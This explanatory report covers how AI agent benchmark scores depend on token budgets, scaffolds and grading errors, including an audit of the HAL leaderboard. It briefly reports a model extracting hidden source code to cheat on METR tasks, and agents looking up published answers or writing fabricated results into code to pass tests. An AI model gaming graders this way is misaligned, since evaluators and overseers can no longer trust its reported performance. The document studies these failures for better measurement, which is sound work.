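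| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks, so a gain of 11.7 points there amounts to between one and two tasks. The small gains on software depend on the token budget they are measured from. Published runs of Terminal-Bench limit time instead of tokens, with a median limit of 15 minutes per task and a range of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits to between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens and measured the gain from the top of that range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of the research, measures from 1 million tokens and reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. Raising the budget would therefore improve scores little for an evaluator whose budget is already generous, but it could improve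 them a lot for one who uses the typical 15-minute limit.

The study also drew on earlier data from two cybersecurity tests. One has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a program to find hidden text. All ten models tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

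AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where agents can check their own work. An agent can run its code or try an attack, see what went wrong and try again. On HealthBench, the models had no tools and no patient to consult, and all six stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues do not conclude that medical questions never benefit from more tokens, because the scaffold or the LLM judge could also have limited the scores.

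The study counts an attempt as a success if any of its submissions is right, even if the model had no feedback and later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission of the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench. The effects of token budget did not change, so the finding that more tokens help is more reliable than the absolute scores. The shop couldn't count successes this way, because a customer keeps the first refund that the assistant pays.

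The feedback is also more realistic for some tasks than for others. A programmer can often run tests to see whether a repair works, but an expert with a hard question usually has nobody to confirm the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they weren't.

Evaluators can also spend the same tokens on one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt at the full budget with ten attempts at a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The short attempts raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but added at most about 6 points on the other three benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts. Reproducing a test therefore requires knowing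 how the tokens were divided between attempts, not just that it allowed 10 million.

### When an attempt runs out of tokens

If an assistant handling a refund is still checking the order when its tokens run out, the evaluator knows only that it had not finished by the cap. It might have succeeded with a few more tokens or a hundred times as many, or the task might be beyond it at any budget. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Most evaluation pipelines score it as zero, the same score they give an assistant that fails by paying the wrong refund.

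Suppose the shop gives an older and a newer model 100 disputes each, with a cap of 10,000 tokens per dispute.

| Result | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong decision | 55 | 25 |
| Out of tokens | 5 | 35 |

Both models score 40%, but the older one ran out of tokens on five disputes and the newer one on 35. With more tokens, they could reach at most 45% and 75% respectively. If the shop raises the cap to 40,000 tokens, and the older model then solves one of its unfinished disputes and the newer one solves 20, their scores would be 41% and 60%, a 19-point gap that the lower cap had hidden.

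AISI found that newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on some benchmarks. The relationship was strongest on the capture-the-flag tasks, where the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between release date and gain was 0.94. The correlation was 0.60 on both Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, which is weaker evidence because six models in random order would reach 0.60 about one time in 15. There was little or no relationship on the other three benchmarks. A low token budget can therefore hide progress, but the data don't show that it does so on every benchmark.

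McFadyen and colleagues also analysed the sources of this progress on the six benchmarks with enough tasks. On all six, newer models solved tasks that older ones could not. They also solved tasks within their reach more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench, and used significantly fewer tokens on four of the six. These are average effects, and AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

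A token cap that is the same for every task lowers scores most on long tasks, which best distinguish strong models. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The relationship was roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

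Only some of the failures in the AISI study were censored in this way. Without feedback, models used up their tokens in 34.5% of Terminal-Bench attempts, but in no more than 8% of attempts on any of the other four benchmarks. Most of the rest ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers. A larger budget probably would not have helped many of those attempts succeed, although the rule that stopped them may have cut off a few models that were about to try something different.

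### One score or a curve

Instead of a single score, an evaluator can report the success rate at every budget up to the cap. McFadyen and colleagues record the number of tokens, κ, that each attempt had used when it first reached its best score, s. The value of the curve at a budget of t tokens is then

S(t) = (1/N) × the sum of s over all attempts with κ ≤ t,

where N is the number of attempts. Suppose the shop's assistant makes five attempts at a dispute. Three succeed, after 4,000, 9,000 and 30,000 tokens, and two never do. The curve stands at 20% for a budget of 5,000 tokens, 40% for 10,000 and 60% for 50,000.

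One set of long runs produces the whole curve, so the evaluator doesn't have to repeat the test at each budget. But the lower part of the curve is only an approximation if the scaffold shows the model how many tokens remain, as Epoch's does on SWE-bench Verified, because a model with few tokens left may submit an answer sooner. The curve also can't fall, because a success still counts if the model later changes its answer, so it won't show when an assistant finds the right refund and then abandons it.

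If a model's score is still rising at the token cap, the final score is a lower bound, but the rise may be small. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if it gains less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, calculated from the last doubling of the budget. A gain of just over 0.3 points in that doubling therefore counts as continued growth. All six models' scores were still rising by this standard on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, but that alone doesn't mean that 100 million would raise them much.

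The main objection to plotting a model's score against its token budget is the cost. AISI found in March 2026 that each doubling of the budget on its cyber tasks added about the same number of points, so each equal gain costs more than the last. Attempts capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model.

Irregular, a security firm that worked with AISI, proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This measure can help set a sensible budget. If the shop spends $60 on 100 disputes and the assistant resolves 40, each success costs $1.50. Spending $90 to resolve 60 is worth considering, because each success still costs $1.50. Spending $150 to resolve 62 raises the average to $2.42, and the two additional successes cost $30 each.

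A single score is enough when the curve is flat over the range that matters, as it was on HealthBench. Otherwise, different readers need different parts of the curve. The shop should look at the score for the budget it intends to pay for. A safety agency has more reason to look at the highest budgets, since a well-funded attacker could afford them. AISI warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. Readers often can't tell which part of the curve a published score represents. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, including benchmark papers, developers' reports and leaderboards, 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no limit on cost.

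### Time horizons under different rules

Some evaluators summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes with a given probability. Length is measured as the time a skilled person would need. On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also increased the apparent speed of progress. The Decoder reports that the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at that budget, compared with every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. A forecast based on only one of these trends could be badly wrong about when models will be able to do a week's work.

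The rule for counting a success can change a model's score more than the budget does. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

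| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule has a problem. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, but nobody observed whether it could. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes rewards the model for getting past the grader. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The usual rule at least gives no credit for cheating, but its 11.3 hours partly reflects how often the model cheated, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often that happens.

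### One standard setup or each developer's best

Evaluators can respond to all this variation by putting every model into one standard setup, or by letting each developer use the setup that suits its model best. The results can be far apart. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model, 62.7% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features. (ARC Prize calls both of them harnesses.)

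The difference lies mainly in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier investigation of this with GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older moves instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the one that scored 62.7%.

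ARC Prize argues that the two setups measure different things. The standard one shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, where each has to decide what to write in its notes. The other shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. OpenAI prefers the second because it matches how people use its models in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. This is a good argument for someone choosing between those products and their rivals, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to know how much of a result comes from the model itself.

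A standard setup may suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning from one step to the next, so a scaffold that discards that reasoning may hurt them more than it hurts a model that relies on written notes. With best-effort setups, a developer that spends months adjusting its scaffold may beat one that spends a week, even if the second has the better model. Epoch warns that customising the scaffold for each model also risks tuning it to the benchmark.

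Using OpenAI's features instead of the standard scaffold can reverse a buyer's conclusion about whether extra reasoning is worth paying for. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 17.5% at its low reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum, so extra reasoning seems well worth the money. With OpenAI's features, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings, so extra reasoning made almost no difference.

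The worst option is to compare scores from different scaffolds. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the same benchmark. Sol's score came from the standard scaffold, while Astra's came from a different one. About 55 points of the 92-point gap remain when both models are tested under the same conditions, and the other 37 come from changing Astra's scaffold.

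Publishing both scores with clear labels, as ARC Prize now does, prevents this mistake as long as people read the labels. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* goes further and recommends that benchmark papers ideally report the range of scores across reasonable variations of the pipeline. Reporting a range would be more honest than reporting a single number, but a range of 40% to 80% for GLM-4.6 would mostly reflect some providers dropping requests.

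An evaluator can also check a setup by trying to reproduce a developer's result before testing other models. The Center for AI Safety did this for its software repair tests, reproducing OpenAI's reported figures for GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's own coding agent (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). A match makes a serious fault in the setup less likely, but it can't show that the setup suits other developers' models.

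If the shop is buying a finished assistant, it should test each product as sold, because it can't change the scaffold. If it is building its own assistant and needs only a model, it should run every candidate in its own scaffold with the token budget it plans to use. A vendor's best score would be a poor guide to that choice. Researchers who track progress over time need to test old and new models with the same protocol, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing them at matched budgets over a wide range. A safety agency that wants to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack should use the best scaffold and the largest budget it can afford, since an attacker could do the same. Even then, a failure would not prove that the model can't carry out the attack.

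## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the later audit of its records

It is hard to test every model with the same setup when tasks take many steps and each benchmark comes with its own software. A team at Princeton University, with collaborators elsewhere, built a standard setup for nine agent benchmarks, called HAL, and described it in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026). HAL publishes each agent's accuracy, cost and logs. Before HAL, the team found, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of its chosen models with the same scaffold. An outside researcher later used HAL's published logs to recompute many of its numbers and found that some were badly wrong.

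### How HAL runs an agent

To test an agent with HAL, a developer wraps it in a single Python function that receives a task and returns the agent's answer. The scaffold inside the function can work in any way. HAL runs the agent in a separate environment from the benchmark's own software, because an old benchmark may need a library version that would break a newer agent. Setting up a benchmark could take a person a week before HAL and now takes hours.

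HAL runs tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines (simulated computers rented from a cloud provider), so an evaluation that would take weeks one task at a time finishes in hours. But model providers start refusing requests when so many agents send them at once, so the response times in HAL's logs may differ from what a single user would experience.

A logging library records every call to a model and the tokens it used, and HAL multiplies the tokens by the provider's prices to get the cost of a run. Another library translates requests into each provider's format. The team found bugs in both. For example, the translation library did not at first support GPT-5's reasoning. Because all nine benchmarks share a harness, the team had to fix such a bug only once, but a bug that nobody notices can affect many results at once.

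The main experiment covered nine models and nine benchmarks in web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service. It took 21,730 rollouts and cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per rollout. Most benchmarks had a scaffold designed for them. The team also tried a general-purpose scaffold, called the Generalist, on three benchmarks. It compared two specialised scaffolds on Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites. Repeated runs would have multiplied the cost. HAL's results pages list a single run for almost every agent, so small differences between agents' scores mean little.

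### Results on models from 2025

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in this experiment, so its results are more useful as evidence about evaluation than as a guide to choosing a model.

Kapoor and colleagues' most surprising result was that a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The comparisons covered four models, each run at a lower and a higher setting, across benchmarks and scaffolds. The result is evidence that extra reasoning did not reliably help, but not that it did harm. If extra reasoning had no effect, chance would produce 21 or more such results about one time in five, and more often if there were many ties. The higher setting for Anthropic's models was also only 4,096 tokens, so the result has little bearing on the budgets of millions of tokens that AISI tested.

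Agents with similar accuracy could differ greatly in cost. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577, and their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the ninefold difference came from the scaffold. Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's did better with SeeAct, so a leaderboard with only one of the two scaffolds would have favoured one company.

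Specialised scaffolds were more accurate than the Generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The Generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so a buyer with a tight budget might still prefer it.

### The Pareto frontier

HAL plots accuracy against cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the agents that offer the best accuracy for the money. An agent is off the frontier if a buyer could get at least the same accuracy for less money, or more accuracy for the same money. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website gives these figures for three agents that use Browser-Use on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks.

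| Model | Accuracy | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 38.8% | $15.15 |
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | $41.69 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 28.1% | $9.22 |

GPT-5 is off the frontier because o3 is both cheaper and more accurate. Among these three models, o3 and o4-mini are both on the frontier because one is more accurate and the other is cheaper.

HAL's frontier also accounts for mixing agents. If a buyer sends half the tasks at random to o3 and half to o4-mini, the expected accuracy is about 33.5% and the cost is $12.19. An agent that scored 30% for $12.50 would therefore be off the frontier, even though neither o3 nor o4-mini alone beats it on both accuracy and cost.

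The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on it for seven, largely because the frontier always includes the cheapest agent. The frontier also depends on prices. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it for one of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in dollars, and for three when they measured it in tokens. OpenAI has cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release, so a frontier drawn before the cut would mislead a buyer today.

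A buyer still has to choose a point on the frontier, and the choice depends on what a failure costs. Suppose one assistant costs $1 per dispute and resolves 60% of the shop's disputes, while another costs $0.40 per dispute and resolves 50%. If each unresolved dispute takes $8 of an employee's time, the average cost per dispute is $1 + 0.4 × $8 = $4.20 with the more accurate assistant and $0.40 + 0.5 × $8 = $4.40 with the cheaper one. If it takes only $4 of the employee's time, the averages are $2.60 and $2.40, and the shop should buy the cheaper assistant.

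### Reading logs with a language model

Because 21,730 logs were too many to read by hand, Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool in which language models search logs for behavior that matches a written description. They described six kinds of behavior, including breaking an instruction, failing to use a tool, checking one's own work and taking a shortcut, and applied the descriptions to 1,634 logs from the benchmarks AssistantBench, CORE-Bench and SciCode (which tests scientific programming). People then checked a sample of the logs that Docent had flagged. This check measures how many of the flags are right, but not how many cases Docent missed.

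The most important discovery came from a separate analysis of τ-bench, whose official code includes a "few-shot" scaffold that shows the model worked examples before each task. Some of those examples came from the test itself. The team found this only after paying for the runs, and no one could have told from the scores alone whether they reflected leaked answers or a good scaffold. The team left the scaffold out of the paper's results and, according to HAL's results page, *TAU-bench Airline*, removed the scores from the leaderboard in December 2025.

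Some agents also gave answers without solving the task, which inflates scores if those answers count as successes. In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent found the published answer, either in a paper or in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, several agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests.

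Other problems made scores too low. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent encountered at least one fault in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though the fault did not necessarily cause the failure. Instructions could also conflict. AssistantBench tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, while a scaffold told them to return an answer and set a separate flag to "false". Some models explained why they had no answer, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

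Agents that checked their work with tools were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This doesn't prove that checking helps, because stronger models may both check and succeed more often.

The logs also show differences between failures that receive the same accuracy score. An agent scores zero on a web benchmark whether it declines to answer or leaks a customer's credit card number while attempting the task. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. For the shop, an assistant that hands a hard dispute to an employee is far better than one that refunds the wrong customer, so the staff should report the two kinds of failure separately.

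### CORE-Bench and the choice of scaffold

HAL's design assumed that one scaffold would suit many models. The researcher Nicholas Carlini cast doubt on that assumption in late 2025, when he ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the score rose from 42% with HAL's specialised scaffold, CORE-Agent, to 78% with Claude Code. Other Claude models responded quite differently to the change.

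| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is -0.4. Opus 4.1 is the best of the four models with one scaffold and the worst with the other. Four models are too few to show a general pattern, but a buyer who relied on the CORE-Agent results would have picked the wrong model for Claude Code. Kapoor isn't sure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

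The grader also marked some correct answers wrong. The benchmark's creators had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range they expected from those runs. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the grader accepted only that number, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a failure. Other tasks had more than one reasonable interpretation. The team checked eight such answers by hand and marked them all correct. It also removed one task that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score from 78% to 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

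These errors had attracted little attention when the best agents scored around 20%, because most failures were genuine. As agents improve, the grader's mistakes make up a larger share of the recorded failures. The team regraded only the answers from Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, so its 95% is not comparable with the other agents' scores, which may contain the same errors. Reproducing real papers can also be harder than the benchmark's tasks, which use only code that runs in under 45 minutes and require only selected results. The team had kept a second set of papers private for testing agents that passed 80%.

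HAL now lists 26,597 rollouts, but Princeton University has paused adding new models to work on measuring agents' reliability. The university's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* recommends repeating each task, varying users' wording and retesting at regular intervals, all of which require more than one run.

### Rollouts that nobody graded

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited HAL and τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, using only the two projects' published files, with no new runs or model calls. Liu found three errors in HAL, and the most serious concerned the Generalist's results on τ-bench's airline tasks.

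τ-bench's grader runs only when a conversation formally ends. That happens when the agent transfers the customer to a person, or when the simulated customer replies with a special stop signal. The Generalist often finished its work without a transfer, sent the customer one closing message and took no further steps. The simulated customer usually didn't answer that message with the stop signal, so the grader never compared the database with the correct result, and the harness stored a score of zero. The grader ran on 98% of the rollouts with Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for τ-bench, but on only 51% of those with the Generalist.

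Liu took the agent's actions from the saved logs, replayed them in a fresh copy of the database and applied τ-bench's own grading rule. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%. A 13-point deficit against Tool-Calling became a tie. These are the results for five of the nine models that HAL ran with both scaffolds:

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded |
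|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

The scores tie on average because the Generalist's large leads with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash offset its deficits with the other seven models. For five of those seven, the Generalist is still behind by three points or less, a gap too small to trust with 40 to 82 rollouts per model.

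Much of the improvement also comes from tasks on which the agent should leave the database unchanged, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. The rule is equally lenient for both scaffolds, so the comparison is fair, but a tie under such a weak rule doesn't prove that the scaffolds are equally good. On the tasks that require a change, the Generalist's accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%, but the evidence for this gain is stronger because each of the 23 rollouts that gained a pass contains the required change. HAL also used all 50 airline tasks, including the 24 that Rabanser and colleagues left out because of reported flaws.

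Liu's method, which replays the agent's actions, mostly reproduced the scores that the grader had already given, matching 97% of them for Tool-Calling and 84% for the Generalist. Almost all of the Generalist's mismatches were passes that the replay marked as failures, so the corrected scores are more likely to be too low than too high. Liu's first report, in September, missed 73 Generalist rollouts that the grader had scored, and Liu published a correction in November.

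Two of HAL's earlier conclusions hold up reasonably well. The evidence for specialised scaffolds on CORE-Bench and SWE-bench doesn't depend on τ-bench's grader. Three of the 36 comparisons of reasoning levels used the Generalist on τ-bench, and accuracy fell with more reasoning in all three. For Claude Opus 4.1 it fell from 54% to 32%, which may partly be due to conversations that never reached the grader. Without these three comparisons, extra reasoning still didn't help in 18 of the remaining 33.

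### Costs and actions counted twice

HAL's cost figures also counted some model calls twice. A scaffold's request to a model often passes through a general library, which calls the provider's own software. The logging library recorded both calls, one nested inside the other, each with the same reply and token count, and HAL added the two counts. Reported usage was exactly double the true figure in 70 of the 134 runs that Liu could check, and correct in 46. For example, the leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.1 with Tool-Calling at $149.98 for a run that cost $74.99.

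Double-counting can change the Pareto frontier if it inflates some agents' costs more than others', though doubling every cost would leave the agents in the same order. Liu did not check AssistantBench, but suppose HAL had counted o3's calls twice there and o4-mini's once. The true cost of o3 would be about $7.58, which is less than o4-mini's $9.22, and o4-mini would drop off the frontier. HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page lists Opus 4.5 at $87 with Claude Code and $169 with CORE-Agent. If only the CORE-Agent figure is doubled, its true cost is about $85, and the two scaffolds cost almost the same. The ninefold gap on Online Mind2Web is less sensitive to this error, since halving the larger figure would still leave more than a fourfold difference.

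Kapoor and colleagues had removed duplicate calls when they prepared logs for Docent, but nobody made the same correction in the pipeline's cost calculation.

The third error in HAL affects researchers who reuse its logs. τ-bench's grader carries out the reference solution in the same environment that the agent used, to find out what the database should contain. The environment adds every action to one list, and HAL saved that list as the agent's actions. The grader's actions appear in 68% of the 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent made no tool calls, yet the record contains the complete correct sequence. Anyone who trained a model on these records would partly be training it on the reference solutions, and anyone who studied how agents fail would see correct steps that the agents didn't take.

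Liu found the grader's actions by comparing each recorded action with the tool calls in the model's own output. Deleting the last few actions from each record wouldn't work, because when the Generalist transferred a customer to a person, the harness added its closing message after the grader had run, which left the grader's actions in the middle of the record.

### When an updated grader changes old scores

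Benchmark maintainers sometimes fix a grader and apply the new version to saved rollouts so that they can still compare old and new agents. Liu tested this practice on τ²-bench, using four versions of its grading software.

The maintainers handled the corrections to the banking tasks well, warning users that scores from before and after were not comparable and publishing tables of both. The corrections still reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs of agents on the leaderboard and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The new ranking is more accurate, but a reader with an old copy of the table would not know it had changed.

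An earlier update changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The release notes listed the changes but did not warn that they affected comparisons. When Liu regraded 800 saved airline rollouts, 77 results changed, some from fail to pass and some from pass to fail. One model lost 7 points and another gained 2.5, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

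The telecom tasks produced the largest error. In some of them the agent works alone, using tools that would otherwise belong to the customer. The regrading program identified these rollouts by a specific agent name, but four files had a slightly different one, so the program rebuilt their environments without the customer's tools. Every action that needed one of those tools failed, and the program printed a warning each time but continued. Scores for the four files fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. A file with the expected name kept its original score, which is good evidence that the name check was the cause.

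### Proposed checks and the maintainers' response

All of these errors produced believable numbers, so nobody could have spotted them by looking at a leaderboard. Liu proposes four inexpensive checks:

- Report the share of rollouts that the grader scored, and count the rest separately instead of as failures.
- Add up costs from the outermost calls only, and publish the ratio between the total for all calls and this corrected total. A ratio of exactly two points to double counting.
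- Label every action in the log with its source: the agent, the simulated user or the grader.
- Name the version of the grader and tasks behind every score, and publish the changes whenever an update alters old results. Regrading should stop with an error if too many replayed actions fail.

Liu also recommends putting a list of known errors inside each downloadable archive, because people who already have a copy may never see a correction on a website.

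These checks would have exposed the errors the audit found, and most need only a few lines of code. A Generalist score labelled "30%, with 51% graded" would have made most readers suspicious. But the checks can't catch a grader that runs every time and applies a bad rule, such as accepting the assistant's last message as true. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends logging the grader's input, rubric and decision, which would help people find both kinds of problem.

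Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. The maintainers reproduced all three and added notices to the leaderboard, dated 5 October. The notices explain that some costs are too high by differing amounts, that the Generalist's airline scores are lower bounds, and that users should remove the grader's actions from the records. The maintainers' confirmation makes the findings much more credible than one researcher's audit alone would. The published scores, costs and archives were still unchanged as of 3 November, so readers who miss the notices can still copy wrong numbers from the table.

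The τ-bench and τ²-bench maintainers had not replied by then, although an outside contributor had proposed a fix for the telecom error. Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards because many pipelines combine graders, scaffolds and logging tools in the same way. That is plausible, but an audit of two leaderboards can't show how common the errors are.

### What benchmark papers disclose

Liu could find these errors because HAL publishes so much. Many benchmark papers disclose far less. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examined twelve well-known papers and their public code. Eight introduced agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and OSWorld, and four introduced older question-answering or programming tests, including MMLU.

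Each paper received scores on up to five subjects: which version of the benchmark and grader it used, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. A subject earned 0 for no disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 1 for full. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older tests 0.66. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models. None fully identified its software environment either, because a name such as "latest" can point to different software a year later. A digest, a code calculated from the software's exact contents, would solve this.

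The scores depend heavily on judgment. A single auditor assigned them in one pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that another auditor could reasonably change several. The auditor had only the abstract and the public code for two agent papers, though excluding both raises the agent average only to 0.40. The cost scores are inconsistent. MBPP, a programming test, received full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench received none for similar information.

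Leaving out cost gives averages of about 0.47 and 0.71, so the gap does not depend on that inconsistency. Removing the scaffold category, which doesn't apply to the older tests, lowers the agent papers' average slightly, to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that including it is what lowers the average. The gap therefore seems real for these twelve papers, but the sample is too small and too selective to represent the field.

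A high score also doesn't mean the results are right. Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide a form that evaluation software can fill in automatically after each run, with fields for the grader's version, the scaffold, the settings, the cost and the number of failures of each kind. The form would help a reader see that two τ²-bench scores came from different graders. But it has no field for the share of rollouts that the grader scored, and HAL could have filled in the cost field with twice the real cost.

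## Making evaluation cheaper by running fewer tasks, from HELM to agents

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the earlier benchmark HELM, reported what its tests cost, unlike the agent papers that Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined. HELM was developed at Stanford University and covers many kinds of written task, called scenarios, such as question answering and summarisation. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article that collects the costs of well-known benchmarks, reports that testing one model on HELM through a provider cost between $85 and $10,926. Open models took 540 to 4,200 hours on a graphics processor. Testing 30 models on 42 scenarios cost roughly $100,000 in total.

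Developers may also test a model many times during training. Pythia, a family of 16 open models for research, comes with 154 saved copies of each model from different stages of training, or 2,464 in all. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues warn in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023) that evaluating such copies can cost more than training.

### How much of HELM was necessary

Perlitz and colleagues simulated cheaper versions of HELM using its published results for 37 models on its 16 core scenarios (about 65,000 examples). They drew 1,000 random selections of examples or scenarios and compared the ranking from each with the original. They measured reliability by the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for agreement between the rankings, so a cheaper version that usually matches the original ranking but sometimes differs greatly from it gets a low score.

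Using a tenth of the examples gave nearly the same ranking, and using 1/400 of them still sorted the models into the same small groups. Dropping whole scenarios made the ranking much less reliable. Even with all 16, a different but equally reasonable choice of scenarios would quite likely have changed the ranking and the winner. This makes sense because the thousandth question of one kind adds little to the first 999, while a new scenario tests something else. Similarly, the shop's staff would learn more from 50 refund requests about ten kinds of problem than from 50 about late parcels.

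The full benchmark could not reliably identify the best model either. HELM's overall score was the share of rival models that a model beat, averaged over the scenarios. When Perlitz and colleagues left one weaker model out of the comparison, the top two models changed places. More examples would not have fixed this, because the problem comes from the scoring rule.

Perlitz and colleagues then designed Flash-HELM, which spends little on weak models and more on strong ones. It divides the ranking into five tiers (1st, 2nd to 4th, 5th to 9th, 10th to 19th, and 20th or below) and requires more precision in the higher tiers. A new model goes through these steps:

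1. The model answers 20 examples per scenario, and the evaluator calculates its rank among the models already tested.
2. The evaluator subtracts the error that ranks usually have at this sample size, which gives the best rank the model could plausibly deserve.
3. If even that rank falls within the tier for which the sample is precise enough, the evaluator stops and reports the result. For the smallest sample, this is the bottom tier.
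4. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the process with 50 examples, then 200, then 1,000, then all of them.

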